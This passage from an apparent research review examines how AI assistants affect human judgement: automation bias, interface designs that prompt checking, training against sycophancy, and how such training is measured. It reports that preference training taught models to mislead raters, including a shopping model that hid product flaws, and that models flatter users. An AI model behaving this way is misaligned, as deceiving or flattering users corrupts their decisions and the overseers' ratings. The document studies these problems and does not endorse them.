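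Less is known about assistants that organisations provide, such as an airline's customer-service chatbot. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies relevant to these systems and found that nearly all measured whether people relied on an answer, but few measured whether people doubted or checked it. Someone who relies on an answer may still have doubted it, or checked it and missed the mistake. The review therefore gives no estimate of how often customers check such a chatbot unprompted.

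### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is an interface step that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists and a "diagnostic time-out", a pause to reconsider the case. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the meals it chose the wrong ingredient to remove.

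Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
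| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but made no significant difference to overall accuracy. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. If those rates held for an AI that was wrong one time in ten, the forcing designs would lower overall accuracy by two to three percentage points, just as the warning label did in the worked model of reliance.

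The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another study, of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations.

Assistants now often produce long drafts, which are harder to judge than a single suggestion. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review five AI-written plans for tasks such as summarising a news article, along with the drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

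The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but its advantage was significant only over the group that considered a failed step, not over the group with no extra questions. In their summary, the researchers call the assumptions question the most effective way to reduce overreliance, but this comparison does not establish that it was better than asking no extra questions.

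A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, reversed the order of all four groups and the finding that people judged faulty drafts less accurately than sound ones. In this analysis, people who looked for assumptions had 55% lower odds of judging the work correctly than people with no extra questions. The reversals could have happened if the analysis accidentally counted mistakes as correct judgements, in which case the assumptions question helped, but the paper does not mention such an error.

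Asking both questions worked no better than asking about assumptions alone. People found answering both more demanding but also more helpful, so their opinion of a design did not reliably show whether it worked.

### Explanations and sources

An explanation makes an answer easier to check if it gives details people can verify. Without them, it may only make the answer more convincing. If an assistant estimates that a roof will cost £11,000 because it has 80 square metres at £110 each plus £2,200 for scaffolding, the homeowner can measure the roof and ask a roofer about the prices. If the assistant attributes the figure to "current market conditions", she has nothing to check but may still find the answer more credible.

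According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with a total of 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations helped on harder tasks, which would have taken more effort without them. When the researchers made the explanations harder to understand, people used them less and followed more wrong suggestions. Differences like these may help explain why the two meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues had different results for explanations.

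Sources can also make answers easier to check. Blanchard and colleagues report that citations and noticeable inconsistencies were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

However, people may rely on a citation instead of checking the answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a study of 46 physicians whose accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with a language model. The physicians also judged whether the sources the model cited supported its answer. When the model was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its answer 34% of the time without a supporting source and 77% of the time with one. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer 92% of the time without a supporting source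 and 35% of the time with one.

A supporting source was therefore associated with a gain of 43 points in the first kind of case and a loss of 57 points in the second. If the source caused both changes, it would improve accuracy only if the model were right in more than 57% of the cases where only the model or only the physician was right. But the study did not assign supporting sources at random, and physicians already inclined to accept an answer may have been more likely to see support for it.

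### Warnings, confidence and colours

A general warning that any answer could be wrong doesn't help people work out which ones to check. Blanchard and colleagues found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. For example, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Warnings also failed to protect people who wrote with a biased autocomplete. Descriptions of where a particular system tended to fail looked more promising, because they helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task.

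The checking rule shows why specific signals can work better. Suppose the homeowner gets 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and each error she misses would waste five hours of her time. If checking an answer takes an hour, checking all of them would take 100 hours and save at most 50. Now suppose a coloured signal marks 20 answers red, eight of which are wrong, and 80 green, two of which are wrong. Checking only the red answers would take 20 hours and could save 40.

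Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a signal of this kind in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave six written cases to 72 doctors trained in using AI. The cases came with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which the doctors could consult if they wanted. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group got only the recommendations, while the treatment group also got a two-part nudge, a change in presentation that leaves people free to choose.

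The first part of the nudge reported ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, to give doctors a realistic idea of how often it is right. The second showed a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for the recommendation in each case. Doctors who got the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be very small or quite large. It is unclear from the trial how much each part contributed.

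The higher score also doesn't show that the doctors thought harder. The colour came from the average rating of three language models, so a doctor could have scored higher just by rejecting anything marked red. That would still help patients, but the doctor would be relying on several AIs instead of one.

The signal may also work less well on mistakes that a model makes by itself. The trial's registry entry, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, lists GPT-5.1 as one of the three models that rated the recommendations. GPT-5.1 may easily detect an error that researchers inserted into its answer, but miss one it would have made itself. If all three models are wrong about the same fact, the light will be green for a recommendation that repeats the error.

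Expressing uncertainty in words or percentages seems to have less effect. In real conversations, Biswas and Lin found that after an answer that expressed uncertainty, the ratio of users who asked for evidence to users who carried on was 10% higher. In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding the AI's stated confidence to its explanation. Neither result rules out a benefit from a confidence figure that accurately separates good answers from bad ones.

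### Who gives an opinion first

Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion should protect people from anchoring on it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared doctor-first and AI-first orders with 70 American doctors. The doctors used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. It analysed each case, compared its analysis with the doctor's, and listed where the two agreed, where they disagreed, and the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

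| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after giving their own answer. The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, than those who answered first.

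Doctors might do better to answer first when the AI is less accurate than this one. The AI in this study was better than the average doctor at these cases, and the researchers planted no errors, so anchoring on its answer would usually have helped. Even with this AI, seeing its opinion second improved these key decisions in 52 cases but made them worse in 12.

Having doctors answer first also created an unexpected problem, because the AI anchored on their diagnoses. In a sample of cases where the AI saw the doctor's answers first, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. It sometimes followed the doctors even though it had been instructed to ignore their answers. Designers could keep the two opinions independent by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answers, and hiding its analysis until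 the doctor has answered.

Doctors gained far more in this trial than in the earlier one by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, which used the same cases and scoring with ordinary GPT-4. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to the collaborative design, but their trial had no group using ordinary GPT-4. Their participants also had more experience with AI and watched a demonstration of how to paste in the whole case. The doctors who answered first also provided the conventional baseline, so part of their improvement could have come from taking a second look at the cases.

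### Questions and arguments instead of conclusions

An assistant can also set out the arguments on both sides and let the user decide. This could counter sycophancy, because a user who expects agreement will see at least some objections. But giving each side equal space can mislead when the evidence mostly supports one side. The user also has to weigh the arguments, which takes effort and some knowledge of the subject.

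An interface can also ask people questions. Danry and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge the logic of statements on divisive subjects. People recognised flawed reasoning more often when an AI turned its explanation into a question than when it told them what was wrong. The AI was always right, however, so the experiment does not show whether questions protect people from an AI's mistakes. A question can also mislead people by directing their attention to the wrong part of a problem.

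In a study cited in *AI Watchdog*, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw a complete solution. A complete solution may give people more steps to check, while a partial one makes them do more of the work themselves. Which is better may depend on whether the aim is to get this answer right or to learn how to solve the next problem.

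Tutoring modes serve the second aim by giving hints and asking for the student's reasoning. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offer such modes, but students can usually leave them and ask for the answer. In the Turkish school trial, a tutor that gave hints avoided most of the harm caused by the ordinary chatbot but did not raise test scores. A voluntary mode may do even less for students who mainly want to finish their homework, since they are the least likely to use it.

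Recent work has focused more on how such roles affect the AI than on how they affect the user. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) identified 17 roles for language models in 113 papers on decision-making, and found that the choice of role could change a model's answers to clinical cases. So telling an assistant to act as a critic or tutor may change the quality of its advice as well as its style. The study did not test whether any of the roles helped doctors make better decisions.

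### What friction costs

In the meal experiment, participants rated forcing designs as more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). Their average trust in the system and willingness to use it often were slightly lower with forcing designs, but not significantly so. The experiment therefore gives only mixed support to the common claim that people dislike these designs. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so designers who rely on user ratings may choose the wrong interface, just as they can end up choosing a sycophantic assistant.

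The benefits may also go mainly to people who enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among participants high in this trait. Among those low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a statistically significant increase. But both groups improved by a similar amount at the easier step of finding the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. Forcing may get most people to look again at the AI's answer, but those who enjoy thinking may be more willing to work out the rest of the correct one.

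A 30-second wait for each answer adds up to 25 minutes a day for someone who asks 50 questions, even though only five of the answers are wrong if the error rate is 10%. People may also learn to click through a compulsory question without thinking. The main experiments were too short to measure this, because participants either used each forcing design for only 13 meals or reviewed only five drafts.

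An added step can even make reliance worse. In the writing experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people who had to imagine a failed step accepted faulty drafts most often, though not significantly more often than people who were asked no extra question. One interviewee complained that the question interrupted their thoughts. People who have answered a question about a draft may also feel they have checked it, even if the question had nothing to do with the error.

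These drawbacks suggest adding friction only where an error would be serious or is unusually likely. An assistant might ask the homeowner for her own estimate before she pays a deposit on a new roof, but not when she wants a synonym for "leak". It would need to recognise which decisions matter, but people do not always say how they will use an answer.

Companies have little commercial reason to slow users down. A user may notice the extra 30 seconds every time but never learn about the mistakes the delay prevented, and can easily switch to a faster assistant. Bluesky users preferred a less hostile feed, so better design need not be unpleasant, but using that feed took no extra effort. Employers have more reason to pay for checking when they bear the cost of mistakes.

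Legal liability can also give companies a reason to make their chatbots more accurate, and perhaps to link an answer to the relevant policy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues describe, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

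Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals directly with automation bias. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants or banks use to assess credit. It would not normally cover a conversation with an AI about the price of a roof.

The article requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of possible automation bias.

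For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This adds an independent check, as long as the second person does not simply follow the first and they do not both simply accept the system's match. The Act does not prescribe a forcing function, a confidence display or a particular order of opinions.

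Awareness of automation bias may do little on its own, given the poor record of general warnings. A recruiter who knows about the bias can still shortlist whoever the system recommends, especially if she has five minutes and no way to check the ranking. An employer could find out whether oversight works by planting known errors in the system's recommendations and counting how many recruiters catch.

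The obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts.

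## Training and testing models to support judgement

Interface designs can prompt people to check a model's answers. Developers can also train the model itself to disagree when it should and to admit what it doesn't know. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents describing the behaviour they want from their models, but these don't show whether the models behave that way.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

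*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude. It says Claude should avoid sycophancy and should not encourage people to use or rely on it when this isn't in their interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, Claude can simply give an estimate to a homeowner who is happy never to learn how to price a roof, but it should help an apprentice roofer who wants to learn to work through the reasoning. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship does them good. The section on honesty adds that Claude should encourage independent thinking and be wary of promoting its own views.

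OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In early 2025, the company wanted ChatGPT to be a "firm sounding board" rather than a source of praise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode" and wants ChatGPT to be less sycophantic*. The October version of the *Model Spec* (2025) compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may politely object to a request that goes against the user's interests but respects the user's final decision. It also forbids the model to pursue revenue for OpenAI. For example, if someone short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, the model should point out that the free plan may be enough.

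OpenAI has since revised the document. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*). On 29 October it reorganised the Spec around five values, including human agency, and dropped most of the detailed guidance on style (Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*). The 2025 wording may therefore no longer apply.

The companies also differ in how firmly they hold to these aims. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists OpenAI's 2025 rule against sycophancy as "user-level". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users can override a rule at this level only with an explicit instruction. A user could therefore switch it off by writing "just tell me I'm right". Users can't override the rule against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance, which OpenAI gave its highest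 level of authority. Anthropic instead asks Claude to weigh the user's wishes against their long-term wellbeing. This allows for unusual cases but makes Claude's behaviour harder to predict.

### Criticism and the gap between aims and behaviour

Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, argue that Anthropic's aims conflict, because it wants Claude to avoid sycophancy but also to be warm and build the kind of relationship people return to, which encourages it to agree with users. They offer no measurements of Claude, but there is evidence that the conflict is real. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points in five models trained to answer more warmly. The training was narrow, however, and training for warmth and accuracy together may avoid some of this loss.

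Wimmer and colleagues also object to Anthropic's comparison between Claude and an experienced professional. People trust professionals to use their discretion partly because professionals who misuse it can lose their licences or be sued, and neither can happen to Claude.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind changes to the document, teach the wrong behaviour by accident or miss unusual situations. A model can also learn to give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong ones elsewhere. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that the GPT-4o update of April 2025 broke a rule OpenAI had already published. The study audited 16 models from six developers against each developer's own published guidelines and found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

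OpenAI has measured how often its own models comply with its Model Spec. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer on a seven-point scale, and only a six or seven counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

The rise in scores since GPT-4o is probably real, though Guo and Wolfe note that the older models were trained under earlier versions of the Spec. The top score is less reliable, because the model that earned it also did the grading and may favour answers like its own. With fewer than three prompts for each part of the Spec, the test also gives little information about sycophancy. Most importantly, the prompts were short and simple and no users took part, so the scores don't measure how the models affect people's judgement.

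### Penalising agreement that the facts don't support

Training a model on examples in which the user's opinion does not predict the correct answer can reduce sycophancy. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei and colleagues (2023) paired claims known to be true or false, such as that a film review was positive, with invented users who agreed or disagreed at random. They left out claims the model could not already judge, because from those it could have learned only to guess. After training, the models repeated users' opinions less often, including on subjects outside the training examples.

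Developers can also add a penalty for agreement to the reward. Shapira and colleagues, who worked out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic, derive the smallest penalty that would prevent this. In the earlier roof example, the agreeable answer scored 1.1 and the accurate one 1.0 because raters added 0.3 for agreement. A penalty of 0.1 would stop training from making the agreeable answer more common, while 0.3 would cancel out the raters' bias.

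If the penalty for agreement is too large, the model learns to contradict people who are right. Suppose the homeowner correctly expects to pay £11,000. An answer that agrees with her scores 1.0 for quality plus 0.3 for agreement, and one that wrongly contradicts her scores 0.8. If the developers subtract 0.6 from every answer that agrees, the right answer scores 0.7, less than the wrong one, and the model learns to contradict her. Developers should therefore penalise only agreement that the facts don't support, which requires them to know the facts.

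Neither study tested whether people who used the improved models judged any better.

### Rewarding honest doubt

Many tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will always score at least as well as one that says "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model with a 75% chance of being right would then average 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points by answering, the same as for "I don't know", so it should answer only when its chance is higher than 75%.

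OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked, published results for two of its models on a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model does better if only accuracy counts. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one, the older model scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4. The two models differed in many other ways, so the comparison shows why scoring matters but not how much a change in the reward would achieve.

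A model can also learn to state how confident it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) had a model give an answer and a probability q that it was right, and used this reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it reports 60%, its average reward is 0.36, but if it reports 100%, the average is 0.20. The model earns the most by reporting its true chance of being right, and it earns more for answers that are more likely to be right. In their tests, this reward greatly improved calibration without lowering accuracy, whereas training for right answers alone made calibration worse.

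Damani and colleagues tested the model on sets of questions, not on users, who may ignore a stated probability. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) tested people and found that they overestimated how often the models' ordinary answers were right. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match each model's own confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The improvement came from the wording, not from new training, but it suggests people can use honest expressions of doubt.

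### Asking for ratings after the consequences

People who rate an answer immediately have to guess whether it will serve them well, and a model can learn to influence that guess. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge answers a model gave before and after preference training. The training did not make the model better at the tasks, but people became more likely to approve its wrong answers, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming.

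In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang and colleagues (2025) showed raters a simulated outcome of a model's advice before they rated it. In one test, a model advised customers in a shop. With ordinary preference training, it learned to hide a product's missing features or to imply that the product had them, which earned good ratings but led to bad purchases. With RLHS, the rater might first see the customer discover that a television lacked the feature she wanted. Models trained this way gave more truthful advice.

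The customers and raters in training were mostly language models, but the researchers also had people use the finished models. People made better choices with the model trained on delayed ratings and were more satisfied once they knew what they had bought.

This method suits shopping because customers soon find out what they have bought. If an assistant advises someone to leave a job, the outcome may take years to appear, and nobody will know how staying would have turned out. Developers can simulate outcomes to avoid the wait, but the feedback is then only as accurate as the simulation. Judging advice by its outcome can also penalise good advice that was unlucky. Rain on one day doesn't show that an assistant was wrong to put the chance at 10%, so developers need to average over many cases.

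### Rewarding what the person learns

A more direct approach is to reward a model for making its readers more accurate. Band and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a model to write passages containing statements of confidence. A second model stood in for the reader, using each passage to estimate the chances of different answers to a related question. The first model's reward depended on how close those estimates came to the truth. In a later test with human readers, people's estimates were also better calibrated when they used these passages than when they used passages from models trained only to be factual.

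Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained an AI tutor on conversations with a simulated student. They rewarded the tutor if the student could solve the problem afterwards, and reduced the reward if the tutor gave the answer away. Without that deduction, the tutor could have earned the reward by dictating the solution. The experiment did not include real students, who get bored, misread hints and forget.

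*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, 2025) reports an exploratory trial of LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, with 165 pupils in British secondary schools. Some pupils got help from a human tutor, and others from LearnLM, with a tutor checking each message before it was sent. Pupils helped by LearnLM solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those helped by human tutors alone. The trial was small, and it tested LearnLM under supervision, so it doesn't show how pupils would do with the model alone. But its measure was close to the right one, which is how well people solve a new problem after the help ends.

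### Steering a model away from flattery

Researchers can also change a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text as the model processes it. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) instructed models to be sycophantic, then to avoid sycophancy, and recorded the average activations for each instruction. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with sycophancy. Subtracting some of this direction from the activations while a model was writing made its answers less sycophantic, but large changes also made the models worse at general knowledge questions.

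Adding the direction during training worked better. Because the addition already makes the model sycophantic, the model learns less sycophancy from flawed training examples. When the researchers remove the addition after training, the model is less sycophantic than it would have been, with little loss of ability. Chen and colleagues tested this on two small models and used another model to judge the answers.

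The table shows how far the evidence for each method extends to people.

| Method | Who used or read the model's answers in the tests |
|---|---|
| Examples with irrelevant opinions (Wei and colleagues) | Nobody, only invented users in the prompts |
| Reward for calibrated confidence (Damani and colleagues) | Nobody, only question sets |
| Ratings after the outcome (Liang and colleagues) | Mostly simulated customers, then people |
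| Reward for the reader's accuracy (Band and colleagues) | A simulated reader in training, then people |
| Reward for the student's success (Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues) | Simulated students |
| Steering (Chen and colleagues) | Nobody, only a model as judge |

Even where people took part, the tests were short. None of these studies measured judgement after months of use.

### What the tests measure

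Most sycophancy benchmarks show a model a user's wrong belief and count how often it agrees. Others, such as ELEPHANT, compare how often models and people validate a user. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn, Free-form Conversations* (Hong et al., 2025) presses the model over several messages and records how soon and how often it changes its position.

HumanAgencyBench (Sturgeon and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an assistant supports users' agency by asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. Language models wrote the users' messages and graded the replies. Of the models tested, Anthropic's supported agency most overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, so a high overall score can hide a serious weakness.

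Companies also report their own figures. In the GPT-5 system card, which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI (2025) gave the main version a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early measurements of real use, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. Anthropic reported in *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. The two companies used different tests and scales, so their results can't be compared directly. All these models are now well behind the leading ones.

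The models did worse in Anthropic's second test, which had them take over real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been too agreeable. Opus 4.5 corrected this in only 10% of the conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. A model that rarely starts flattering users may still fail to stop once a conversation has become flattering, which matters in the long conversations where people have developed delusions.

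### Testing the person as well as the model

A model can perform well alone without helping people make better judgements. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual sources. Those using the models often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. Conversations with simulated patients did not predict these failures, which is a reason for caution about methods tested only on simulated users.

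A lower-scoring model can also serve people better. Suppose assistant A is right 90% of the time and always sounds sure, so people accept all its answers and are also right 90% of the time. Assistant B is right 88% of the time, but it marks a fifth of its answers as doubtful. Its unmarked answers are right 97% of the time, and its marked answers 52% of the time. If people check the marked answers and get 90% of those questions right, their overall accuracy is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 90% = 95.6%. If they ignore the marks, their accuracy is 88%. A would score higher in a test of the models alone, whether or not people checked B's marked answers.

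To test whether an assistant improves judgement, researchers could recruit trainee builders who regularly estimate the cost of jobs. They would randomly assign each trainee to an assistant trained on immediate ratings, the same model trained on outcomes, or no assistant. After three months, all the trainees would price new jobs alone, say how confident they were and decline any job they couldn't judge. They would also review estimates containing mistakes the assistants had made. The researchers would repeat the tests a month later and compare the estimates with the final bills.

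A trial would need about 700 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between them. If a fifth dropped out, it would need to start with nearly 900 in each. Such a trial costs far more than running a benchmark overnight, so companies can't run one for every update. They could run one about once a year to find out which cheap tests predict its results.

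### Who decides what counts as better judgement?

A homeowner who estimates the price of a roof can check her estimate against the bill, but she has no such check when she decides whether to forgive her sister. A company that trains a model to improve decisions like the second has to choose what counts as an improvement, and Wimmer and colleagues doubt that Anthropic consulted widely enough. They counted 17 outside commenters on Anthropic's constitution, all based in the United States or Europe, and found no human rights expert among them. They relied on public profiles, so some details may be wrong.

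Developers can partly answer this with a more limited aim: training a model to make sure that the user knows the relevant facts, has heard the sister's likely side of the story and isn't surer than the evidence allows, without training it to favour forgiveness. Even this requires choosing which facts are relevant. OpenAI accepts that intelligence alone can't settle such trade-offs, and argues that a public document at least lets people see and dispute them. But being able to dispute the document doesn't give outsiders any power to change it. Wimmer and colleagues quote a reviewer who calls the constitution a document "about values, but not about governance".

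Anthropic's test of whether a person would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on an assistant has a similar problem. People misled by an assistant may still endorse relying on it, as the high ratings from Claude users who had adopted false beliefs suggest. The test works better if people reflect after seeing the outcome or hearing from someone else.

### Paternalism and political steering

An assistant that corrects its users may start to manage them, for example by lecturing someone who only wanted a recipe or treating an unusual choice as an error. OpenAI argues that it would be judging morality on a very broad scale if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society. Askell and colleagues describe moralising as disrespectful.

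An assistant can correct a user's belief and still leave the decision to the user. If a homeowner wants to spend her savings on a copper roof, the assistant can tell her that copper costs several times as much as tile and then help her find a supplier. If it said nothing, she would still be free to choose, but with a false idea of the price. When she wants only encouragement, she can ask for it, knowing that it isn't an independent opinion.

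This reply is weaker in politics, because an assistant can steer people by choosing which true facts to mention. Presenting facts and evidence was the most persuasive approach in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A company could correct one party's exaggerations and overlook the other's without saying anything false.

Developers can check for this by sending a model matching requests from opposite sides. Anthropic did so with 1,350 pairs of prompts in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). With Claude as the main grader, it rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed in 94% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97% and GPT-5 in 89%. Even-handedness isn't the same as accuracy. If one side makes more false claims on a subject, an accurate assistant will correct that side more often, so matched prompts should include claims that are equally well or badly supported.

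### Needless contradiction and lost customers

A model that avoids sycophancy by disagreeing more often can be just as unhelpful. Anthropic attributes Haiku 4.5's better result in its second test to training that emphasised pushing back, and admits that users could sometimes find the pushback excessive. A model that contradicts everyone would get a perfect score on a benchmark that includes only false beliefs.

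Tests should therefore include users who are right. Suppose new training lowers the earlier assistant's rate of agreement from 95% to 60% for true claims and from 80% to 20% for false ones. If a user is 60% sure of a claim, the assistant's agreement should now raise her confidence to 82% instead of 64%. But its disagreement should lower her confidence only to 43% instead of 27%, because the assistant now objects to 40% of true claims. Users who learn this will start to ignore its objections. Training should aim to widen the gap between the two rates rather than lower both.

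The ratings in Naveed and Fain's experiment suggest that users may also leave for a product that agrees with them. The company they leave can then no longer protect their judgement.

But neither that experiment nor Conlon and Schwardmann's shows that people want as much agreement as possible, and a model that disagrees kindly may lose fewer users. Companies would also gain less from flattery if regulators or large customers required them to publish comparable sycophancy results.

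OpenAI may soon have its own evidence on whether people keep using a less flattering assistant. Its 29 October 2026 update made GPT-6's replies shorter and less flattering on the Free and Go plans, but left the main GPT-6 model on Plus and Pro unchanged, according to Releasebot. OpenAI could compare how often people on each plan returned before and after the update. The comparison wouldn't measure whether their judgement improved, and shorter replies could account for part of any difference.
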